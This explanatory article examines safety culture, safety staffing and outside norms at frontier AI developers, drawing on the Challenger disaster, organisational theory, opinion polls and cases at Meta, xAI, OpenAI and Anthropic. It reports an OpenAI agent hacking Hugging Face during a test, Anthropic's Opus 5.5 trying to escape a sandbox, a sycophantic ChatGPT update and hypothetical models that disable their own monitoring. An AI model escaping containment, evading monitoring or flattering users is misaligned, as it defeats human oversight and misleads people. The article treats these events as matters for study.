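# AI companies' internal culture, outside norms, and the staffing and authority of safety teams

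## What are internal culture, outside norms and safety staff?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs safety staff, whose main work is to find, reduce or judge the harms of the company's models, alongside the people who build and sell those models. Their employees pick up ideas about what is normal, how much risk is acceptable and who may delay a launch. Legislators, regulators, the public and engineers in older hazardous industries may have different ideas about these matters.

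A company may take risks that outsiders would refuse, or it may be stricter than anyone outside demands. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own safety standards. An employee or an independent investigator might explain the decision differently.

### Organisational culture

Organisational culture is the shared assumptions and habits that shape what members of an organisation see as normal, important and allowed. Much of the vocabulary comes from Edgar Schein, a management scholar at MIT. He defined culture in the MIT Sloan Management Review article *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops while coping with its problems. Because the assumptions have "worked well enough to be considered valid", the group teaches them to newcomers as the right way to see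 things.

Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, sorts culture into three levels by visibility. The most visible level is artifacts, which are whatever a visitor can see or hear, such as the office, the jargon, the organisation chart and the way meetings run. Artifacts are easy to see but hard to interpret. Schein gives the example of pyramids, which both the Egyptians and the Mayans built. The Egyptian pyramids were tombs, while the Mayan ones were both tombs and temples.

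Stated values, which lie below the artifacts, are the reasons members give for what they do. People can sincerely hold these values and still act differently. Hewlett-Packard professed teamwork and consensus, which it called "The HP Way", but engineers in its computer division found that competing and politicking got them promoted.

Basic assumptions are the deepest level of culture, and members no longer notice that they hold them. In Schein's example, a manager proposes more advertising when sales fall. At first this is only her opinion, and colleagues can dispute it. After it works repeatedly, people forget that it was ever a proposal, and anyone who questions it seems foreign or a little mad. Other beliefs reach the same status without being tested, because they can't be and agreement is comfortable. Schein includes some beliefs about strategy here, since the link between strategy and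 performance can be hard to prove. A company's conviction that the world is better off with that company at the frontier of AI looks like a belief of this sort.

A hypothetical launch decision illustrates these levels. A company plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday, a tester reports that the model gave usable help with a dangerous laboratory procedure in 3 of 200 attempts. The artifacts are a launch checklist with a safety item, a dashboard that shows the item in amber, and a Tuesday meeting where the tester gets five minutes to speak. The stated value, on the website and on a poster in the office, is that safety comes first, and nobody at the meeting disputes it. But everyone there also assumes that a rival will release something similar within weeks, that the company can patch the model after launch because it always has, and that anyone who wants a delay must prove the danger.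 The team adds a filter, ticks the safety item and launches on Thursday.

A second company has the same checklist, dashboard and poster, and differs only in its assumption that whoever wants to launch must prove the model safe. With only two days to explain three bad answers, it delays the launch. An outsider who read every document from before the Tuesday meeting could not have distinguished the two companies.

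### Safety culture

Safety culture is the part of an organisation's culture that determines how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with speed, cost or output. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in its 1986 report on that year's reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Others began using the term before its meaning was settled, so the panel defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that, as an overriding priority, safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

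The panel expected every nuclear organisation to reply that it already did all this, so it went on to ask about things that somebody could check. It asked whether bonuses depend on output alone or also on safety performance, whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available, and what managers tell people who are worried about the delay when a plant restarts late for safety reasons.

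The IAEA panel's first account of Chernobyl relied on the Soviet view, which blamed the operators almost entirely. Its revised report in 1992 gave more weight to the reactor's design and found a deficient safety culture among the Soviet designers and regulators as well as at the plant. Soviet regulations had contained many of the right requirements, but nobody had enforced them. Applying this to an AI company means examining the executives who set launch dates as well as the engineers who run the tests.

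Safety culture still has no agreed definition. *What is safety culture?*, an RSSB page for the British rail industry, lists definitions ranging from "a safety ethic" to "the way we do things around here". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) is more useful for judging a company because its definition includes a commitment by leaders and staff "to emphasize safety over competing goals".

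Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that traditional safety thinking applies to AI, contrary to what they see as a common belief that AI is too novel for it. They write that in disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, people knew of the hazard beforehand and the organisation failed to act. They see similar conditions in the technology industry: permanent rush, badly chosen incentives, and compliance for show. They also dismiss worries about hypothetical future AI systems, which many alignment researchers work on. One can accept the organisational lesson without the dismissal, because rush makes people miss things whichever harm they are looking for.

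### Four kinds of outside norm

Outside norms are the standards by which people outside the company judge it, and they vary in how binding they are. Some are laws, and the state can punish a company that breaks them. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The research organisation METR quotes the law in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

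Regulators can state expectations for safety culture that they cannot enforce. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission addressed its 2011 policy statement on safety culture to everyone it licenses, but explained that a policy statement is not a rule and cannot be enforced against a licensee. Some commenters on the draft still asked how the commission would enforce it. Reactor operators nevertheless have reason to pay attention to the statement, because the commission considers safety culture when it oversees reactors.

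Public attitudes are what people outside the company want or will tolerate. A company doesn't break any rule by going against them, but it may face new rules later if enough voters object.

The remaining standard is what competent firms in other hazardous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, do routinely. The IAEA, for instance, expects large nuclear organisations to keep an independent internal unit that oversees safety work and reports to senior management. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *Frontier AI Auditing* and conclude that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They are arguing for more auditing, and several of them work for organisations that assess AI, but readers can check the comparison themselves.

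These norms can conflict. Soviet authorities approved the basic design of the Chernobyl reactor type although it failed many of the country's own design requirements, so a plant could satisfy its regulator while violating the written rules. A developer today could publish a modest framework and follow it, which would meet that part of the Californian law, yet have no independent safety unit of the sort a nuclear operator would take for granted. The claim that such a company "departs from the outside norm" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which norm.

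### What safety staff do

Alignment researchers try to make models pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Before a launch, they develop training methods and test how the model behaves when it could cheat or deceive. They may also help write a description of the intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec. CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that the company reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document. Researchers can measure how far a given model falls short only by testing it.

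Other staff test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into a computer network, or automating AI research. Testers have to elicit the model's best performance, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. For an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much it helped novices, checked whether it could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. The tests produce a finding on whether the model has crossed a threshold that the company set beforehand.

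Where it has, safeguards staff build defences against misuse. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and limit who can use it. At launch they should have working controls and a record of how these held up when colleagues tried to break them.

Security staff protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run it without the company's filters. Before a launch, they report on who could steal the weights and what defenses are in place. They also have to keep models from escaping. In July 2026, during a test, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since written that nobody should rely on a closed test environment alone to contain a highly capable model, and that it now monitors its frontier models in most of their uses.

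Policy and ethics staff write the rules for users and study how the company's models affect particular groups and society. Their work is meant to catch mistakes like one described by Kroll and colleagues, in which the developers of an American healthcare model used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients spend less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, although the developers had worried about bias from the start. Before a launch, these staff deliver a usage policy and contribute to the system card, the company's description of a model's tests and risks. In the self-published article *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, Samadi (2026) notes that internal review and "selective disclosure" come before such a document, so readers see what the company chose to release.

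None of this work has clear boundaries. Kroll and colleagues think much of what is called AI safety only makes the product work better, and a researcher who gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully is plausibly improving both safety and the product. A count of safety staff therefore means little without a list of the jobs it includes.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. METR introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies had published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the South Korean firm Naver. In most frameworks, the company names a worrying capability in advance, tests for it, and promises to apply the matching safeguards or hold the model back if the model has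 it.

OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, uses two thresholds. A model reaches "High" in biology, for example, if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model. At "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026. It had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

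Frameworks vary in how firmly they bind a company. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. The company also writes the text, interprets it and can revise it. Two weeks before the Astra announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. Such a rewrite may tighten the rules in light of new evidence or loosen them to let a product through, and only comparing the old and new texts would show which. The Californian law now requires the developers it covers to follow their own frameworks, though they still largely choose the wording.

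### Headcount, resources and authority

Headcount is the number of people who do safety work. Resources are what those people have to work with, chiefly computing power, time and access to the models. Decision authority is the recognised power to delay, restrict or stop a training run or a launch, rather than only advise on it. The IAEA distinguished these in 1991. It asked for enough experienced staff to work "without undue haste or pressure" and for the funds and equipment they need, and it covered lines of authority under a separate heading.

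Headcount can be a poor measure of a safety team's resources at an AI company, because so much depends on computing power. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% of compute overhead, which a staff list would not show. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. Authority is even harder to see from outside. OpenAI writes that a model must pass one safety review before employees use it for practical work and another before public release, but the reviewers' power depends on whether they can refuse approval without being overruled.

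Suppose one company employs 200 safety staff. They receive the finished model four days before launch, share 1% of the company's computing power, and send their findings to a product manager, who decides whether to launch. A smaller rival employs 15 safety staff, lets them work on the model throughout training with 10% of its computing power, and allows their head to refuse a launch. The first company has far more safety staff, but they cannot stop a launch. The rival's head of safety can, but 15 people cannot test for everything, and the power to refuse a launch is little help against dangers they had no time to look for.

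## How far apart are AI companies and the public?

Pollsters have surveyed the American public about AI many times, and have also surveyed AI researchers and business executives. None of the main surveys sampled the staff of frontier developers, so the nearest substitutes are the researchers and executives, most of whom work elsewhere.

### Experts and the public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most direct comparison. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October that year. The experts lived in the US, had written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024, and said their work related to AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of AI statistics, includes further results from the same survey.

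| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Think AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Expect a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Expect a positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
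| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts and the public differ most over what AI will do for people. They are much closer on bias, elections and trust in companies, and both groups are more likely to fear that the US government will regulate AI too little than too much. Many experts apparently like the technology without trusting the companies that sell it.

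Pew Research Center found that 60% of experts at universities lacked confidence in those firms, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The private-company group is the closest the survey gets to the staff of AI developers, but it could include experts at other kinds of companies, such as banks. The difference may arise because working in an industry leads people to trust it, or because people who already trust an industry choose to work in it.

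Experts also expect faster progress in AI than the public does. In a forecasting exercise described by Stanford HAI, experts predicted that generative AI would assist about 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the public predicted 10%. The chapter's summary gives the experts' figure as 80%, but this looks like a misprint because the chapter elsewhere puts the gap at about 8 points. Lower expectations may explain some of the public's lack of enthusiasm for AI, since people who doubt that it will do much have less reason to accept its risks.

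O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found a similar pattern in a larger and more international sample. They emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. They took the public's views from British surveys from 2023. Among researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. Among the public, 36% did not believe that AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, a view that fewer than 1% of researchers shared. But both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

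Many AI scientists who see large benefits in AI also see large risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the public's share. In their own survey, about two thirds of researchers wanted the makers of AI systems to be responsible for what those systems do in the world. Researchers at firms were more likely than other researchers to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, which fits Pew's finding about employers.

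Only about 3% of researchers in this survey named existential risk, such as human extinction, when asked to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term dangers. However, the 3% excludes anyone who would have put extinction second, and another 4% named alignment and control, a closely related worry. The respondents were also mostly academics, surveyed in the summer of 2024, so the figure is poor evidence of what people at OpenAI or Anthropic think now.

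Poll results on regulation depend heavily on the question. In a June 2026 survey of 1,690 US adults by the polling firm Verasight, 89% supported making AI companies disclose safety-test results for their most powerful systems, 89% supported independent review before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Respondents could support or oppose each idea, and the published answers include no "not sure". A 2025 survey of all 50 states, reported by Stanford HAI, did offer that option. In that survey, 41% thought federal regulation would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. Both polls lean towards more regulation, but the 50-state survey is probably the better guide to how many people have a settled opinion.

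American opinion on AI is also unusual. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed and well below the 54% average. Developers that sell worldwide also serve countries where people are far keener on AI than Americans are, particularly in Southeast Asia.

### Executives and the safety budget

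Just Capital, a US nonprofit that promotes responsible business, has polled the public, investors and corporate leaders about AI three times since autumn 2025. Each poll included about 100 corporate leaders, who were senior executives and board members at organisations with at least 500 employees. They come from many industries, so most of them probably buy AI rather than build it.

Just Capital asked the public, investors and corporate leaders what share of total AI investment, excluding infrastructure, companies should spend on AI safety. In the latest answers, from April 2026, 59% of the public and 56% of investors chose more than 5%, while 54% of corporate leaders chose up to 5% (Just Capital, *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives*, 2026). Corporate leaders, like the other two groups, ranked safety and security as their top concern about AI in every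 round of the survey.

The previous poll, from January 2026, produced a similar split. In Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026), 59% of the public again wanted more than 5%, as did 49% of investors, while 66% of corporate leaders chose up to 5%. The samples of investors and corporate leaders were only about 100 each, so the changes in those groups between January and April could easily be due to chance.

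The 5% does not apply directly to a frontier developer. Computing power, which safety research also needs, is among such a company's largest costs, and the question leaves much of it out by excluding infrastructure.

The same polls can't establish whether the public has become more optimistic about AI, because the group surveyed changed. In Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025), 58% of US adults expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years. Later polls found 66% in January 2026 and 70% in April, but they left out people who neither used AI nor had any interest in it. In April, this excluded about 20% of people. If all of them had expected AI to do more harm than good, the share of optimists in the whole population would have been 56% (0.8 × 70%), slightly lower than in the first poll. Just Capital warned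 readers about the change in its spring report, but in the next one called the public's growing optimism the survey's most consistent positive trend.

### What frontier staff think

The best available evidence of opinion inside the frontier developers is an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that it had 1,134 signatories on 28 July 2026, the day they published it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,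 OpenAI, and Meta*) that they "don't want a pause".

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi noted that Elon Musk's company xAI was conspicuously missing.

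Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that they were 8 to 10% of all frontier employees, in a post that thezvi quotes. That would mean a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. On launch day, Andrew Trask had made a more careful estimate using staff numbers from LinkedIn, which thezvi reproduces. He estimated that 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division, or about 4% of some 26,000 people overall. Dividing Wang's later total by Trask's workforce gives about 5%, and including Meta's AI staff in the workforce would lower that. LinkedIn profiles give only a rough count of employees, but Wang's percentage looks too high unless she meant a narrower group, such as researchers.

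Some of the 95% who didn't sign may still agree with the letter, since some will not have seen it and others avoid signing anything in public. The signatures, however, may overstate support, because management approved of the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so an OpenAI employee who signed was agreeing with the company. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories kept their names private, so some of them presumably still saw a risk in signing.

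The letter's wording was also loose enough for people with very different views to sign. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic writes that he does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell writes that, without international governance, what the industry is doing is "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants America to keep its lead. thezvi, who supports the letter, thinks its vaguest phrases were deliberately ambiguous so that more people would sign.

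The letter shows that well over a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, including people who run the research, will publicly back preparations for a slowdown, so worry about AI is not confined to the public. But the signatories and the public worry about different things. Americans in Pew's survey were especially anxious about losing jobs and human connection, while the signatories wrote about AI research accelerating until nobody can understand or control the results. A company could take its staff's fears seriously and still neglect what bothers most of its customers.

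### Meta's chatbot rules

A company's conduct can depart from outside norms even when its employees' opinions don't. Few people at any company would tell a pollster that a chatbot should flirt with children, yet Meta had written rules that allowed it. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though they forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

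Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them.

The two accounts are compatible. The passages may well have contradicted Meta's other policies, but several departments still let them through. Either the reviewers did not read closely or the examples did not seem strange to them, and an outsider can't tell which. The document is strong evidence of what Meta permitted, but weaker evidence of how often its chatbots had such conversations with children.

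Outsiders reacted quickly. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they protected children who used their companion chatbots. Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm and suicide with teenagers. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls.

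### Grok's sexualised images

xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which replies to users publicly on the social network X. Around the start of 2026, people discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or less. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of the images. It is also an old opponent of X, which sued it in 2023, so the total deserves some caution, but nobody seriously disputes that the practice was widespread.

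Musk said that users who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, and that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This did little to help the people in the photographs, and within a week X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing.

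Reuters reporters tested Grok after these changes and still got sexualised pictures, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests. This comparison is the most telling evidence in the case because it shows that xAI departed from its direct competitors' practice as well as from public attitudes. xAI would struggle to argue that competition forced it to offer the feature when its main rivals did not offer it.

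The images may also have broken the law in several countries. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. That month, the British media regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By contrast, in its dispute with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), Anthropic wanted stricter limits on the use of AI than the government did. The department was already using Anthropic's Claude, and in early 2026 it demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to everything except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that current AI was not reliable enough to control weapons without a human.

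The department replied that it had no interest in using Claude for either purpose, but objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military may carry out. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not the chief executive of Anthropic. Anthropic's position also has some merit, because law often lags behind new technology, and companies in other industries also refuse to sell for some legal uses.

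Employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter taking Anthropic's side. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The signatories accused officials of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". Unlike the people who later signed "Pacing the Frontier", they asked for limits while their own managers were discussing a deal, so their signatures are better evidence of independent opinion.

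On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department that night. Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

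Anthropic had been more cautious than the government about what the military could do with its models, but a few months later the government was stricter about who should have access to them. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with US export controls.

The public doesn't clearly favour either side. In June 2026, Verasight asked US adults who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety. Of those surveyed, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. That suggests little support for letting Anthropic set the terms. But the question was about safety disputes in general, and a person could want the government to have the final say over AI and still object to the government using Claude to watch them.

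## Why does a company's culture drift from outside norms?

Several departments at Meta approved chatbot rules that appalled outsiders when Reuters published them. A company's culture can drift this far without any change in staff, because people get used to warning signs, write policies that barely affect their own work, do what their employer rewards, and ask colleagues rather than outsiders what is reasonable. Sociologists have studied these processes in older organisations for decades, but much of the evidence about AI companies comes from people who resigned.

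### Normalisation of deviance

Normalisation of deviance occurs when people gradually come to accept departures from a safety rule because earlier departures did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

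The fault was in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers had assumed the gas would not damage the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found it had eroded a primary ring.

Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, investigated the anomaly and traced the damage to the putty that shielded the ring. They calculated how much erosion was likely and found in tests that a ring with more damage than this would still seal. The joint also had a backup ring. With this explanation, NASA classed the erosion as an acceptable risk and kept flying.

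After that decision, engineers expected some erosion, even though the design allowed none, and treated only worse damage as unusual. When worse damage occurred, they explained that too. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, gas got past a primary ring. A few months later, a primary ring burned through and the backup began to erode. NASA responded with a formal constraint on further launches, but the manager of its booster project waived it for one flight after another.

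Freezing weather was forecast for Challenger's launch. The night before, Thiokol's engineers argued by telephone against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the cold flight a year earlier. NASA's managers attacked the evidence, which was patchy because gas had also got past a ring on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, with nobody from NASA's safety office on the call.

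Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the rules, though she had begun by suspecting that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. She thought this made the case especially disturbing. Each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it. By 1986 the engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe, but they had only a worry and a few data points.

Sometimes a rule is too strict, and relaxing it isn't deviance. But the evidence for relaxing it has to apply to the next case too. The tests that reassured NASA about O-ring erosion gave little evidence of how a ring stiffened by cold would behave.

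At an AI company, the best evidence of drift would be a series of launch records. Suppose testers find in March that a model tries to escape its test environment in 1 of 1,000 runs, and the company halts work to investigate. If a rate of 1 in 100 passes without comment in September, and the only new evidence is that nothing bad happened in between, the company has normalised the problem. A longer halt in response to the higher rate would show that it hadn't. The rate from a single launch isn't enough to tell which has happened. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed this itself, but judging whether its standards have slipped would require knowing what it did about similar results in earlier models.

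### Decoupling

An organisation can also keep a strict rule on paper while working by another one, as John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*. Governments, funders and customers expect a respectable organisation to have certain departments and policies, so it sets them up and gains money and legitimacy. Some of these policies obstruct the work, but the organisation cannot drop them without alarming outsiders. Instead, it loosens the connection between the policy and people's daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

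Decoupling lasts because people avoid looking closely. Managers assume that staff are acting in good faith, and they set goals that are hard to fail. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, a hospital aims to treat patients rather than cure them, and a school aims to produce students rather than learning. An AI company could promise to run safety evaluations, which it can always do, rather than to find out whether its model is safe. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, since the person who writes the policy may believe every word but have no part in setting launch dates.

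Some former employees describe this kind of gap. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in the autumn of 2026, told the journalist Ezra Klein that the company kept training and deploying dangerous models while publishing warnings about them. He also said that work in the office stayed frenetic while Sam Altman publicly agreed that the industry had to pace itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote when he left in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

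Neither statement quite establishes decoupling. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework permits such launches with suitable safeguards, so OpenAI can be following its own policy when it publishes a warning and then launches. Sharma said that living up to one's values was hard, which is true in most jobs, and gave no example in that sentence.

Internal dates and decisions would be better evidence. If a company regularly announces a launch date before its testers finish, and no test result ever changes the date, then the policy is probably for show. A costly decision that the policy required would be evidence against this. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such decision, in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed the company's own safety tests. That rules out the claim that the policy never affects a launch.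 It is weaker evidence about ordinary launches, since OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time and had unusually strong reasons to hold the model back.

### Rewards

Within days of a launch, a product team can see how many people use the new model, and within months the revenue may raise the value of the staff's shares. A safety team that prevents an accident has no comparable result to show, because the accident doesn't happen.

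Suppose that skipping a two-week check carries a 2% chance of serious harm. A company that skips it on ten launches has about an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of causing no serious harm. It also saves twenty weeks, and if no harm occurs, its managers can cite ten apparent successes the next time someone asks for the check. A rival that does the check every time sees only the delays. Rewards like these help normalise deviance, even among people who care about safety.

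OpenAI documented a small case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025, it updated the model behind ChatGPT and made it so flattering that it endorsed users' bad ideas. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the formal tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and called the decision to launch a mistake. As with Thiokol's engineers, the testers' concern carried less weight than the numbers, although the consequences here were far milder. OpenAI's account is better evidence than most accounts by former employees, because the company was describing its own error.

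Former staff have made the broader argument too. Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in October 2024. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that AI companies' interests diverge from society's, and that companies have further reason to cut corners because their safety is hard to verify. He was writing about the industry, not OpenAI in particular. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig expected these promises to erode because the company was "building an economic engine" that would push against them, Tech Brew (2026) reports. If OpenAI still keeps the promises after several years of advertising revenue, that would be evidence against her prediction.

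An outsider with access could also compare the pay and promotions of people who shipped a product on time with those of people who delayed one over a safety worry that turned out to be unfounded. Unfounded worries are the more useful test because almost any company will praise an employee whose warning proved right. If people who raise honest false alarms do as well as their colleagues, pay and promotions probably aren't discouraging staff from speaking up.

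### Insularity

Staff at frontier developers can't discuss unreleased models with friends or with engineers in other industries, and long hours leave them less time to see either, so their colleagues become the main judges of what is reasonable. Robinson told Klein that OpenAI's staff were running on their last reserves, with a lot of adrenaline. People in that state are unlikely to ask engineers in other fields, such as aviation, what they think of a shutdown procedure.

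They can also come to share goals that seem odd to outsiders. In an interview transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said he had joined to build useful tools, such as ones that help with calendars. He said his colleagues were very enthusiastic about artificial general intelligence that would replace people in the economy. Job losses are among the American public's main fears about AI.

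An insular culture doesn't necessarily make people complacent about risk. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes Robinson as someone from outside Silicon Valley who was sceptical of catastrophic risks when he joined in 2023, but decided after three years that he couldn't dismiss them. The column suggests that he may have absorbed some of his employer's assumptions, for instance in how he talks about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". He may instead have seen evidence that outsiders hadn't, and his change of mind fits either explanation.

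Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving staff and outside safety engineers the same written cases, such as a model that disables its own monitoring once in 500 runs, and asking each group whether to proceed. If insularity matters, new employees' answers should start close to the outsiders' and move towards their colleagues' over the next year or two. The researchers would have to follow the same people throughout, because otherwise they might only be measuring who chose to stay. They would also have to ask for reasons, because a new employee who changes their answer after seeing a convincing test result has learned something, which isn't evidence of insularity.

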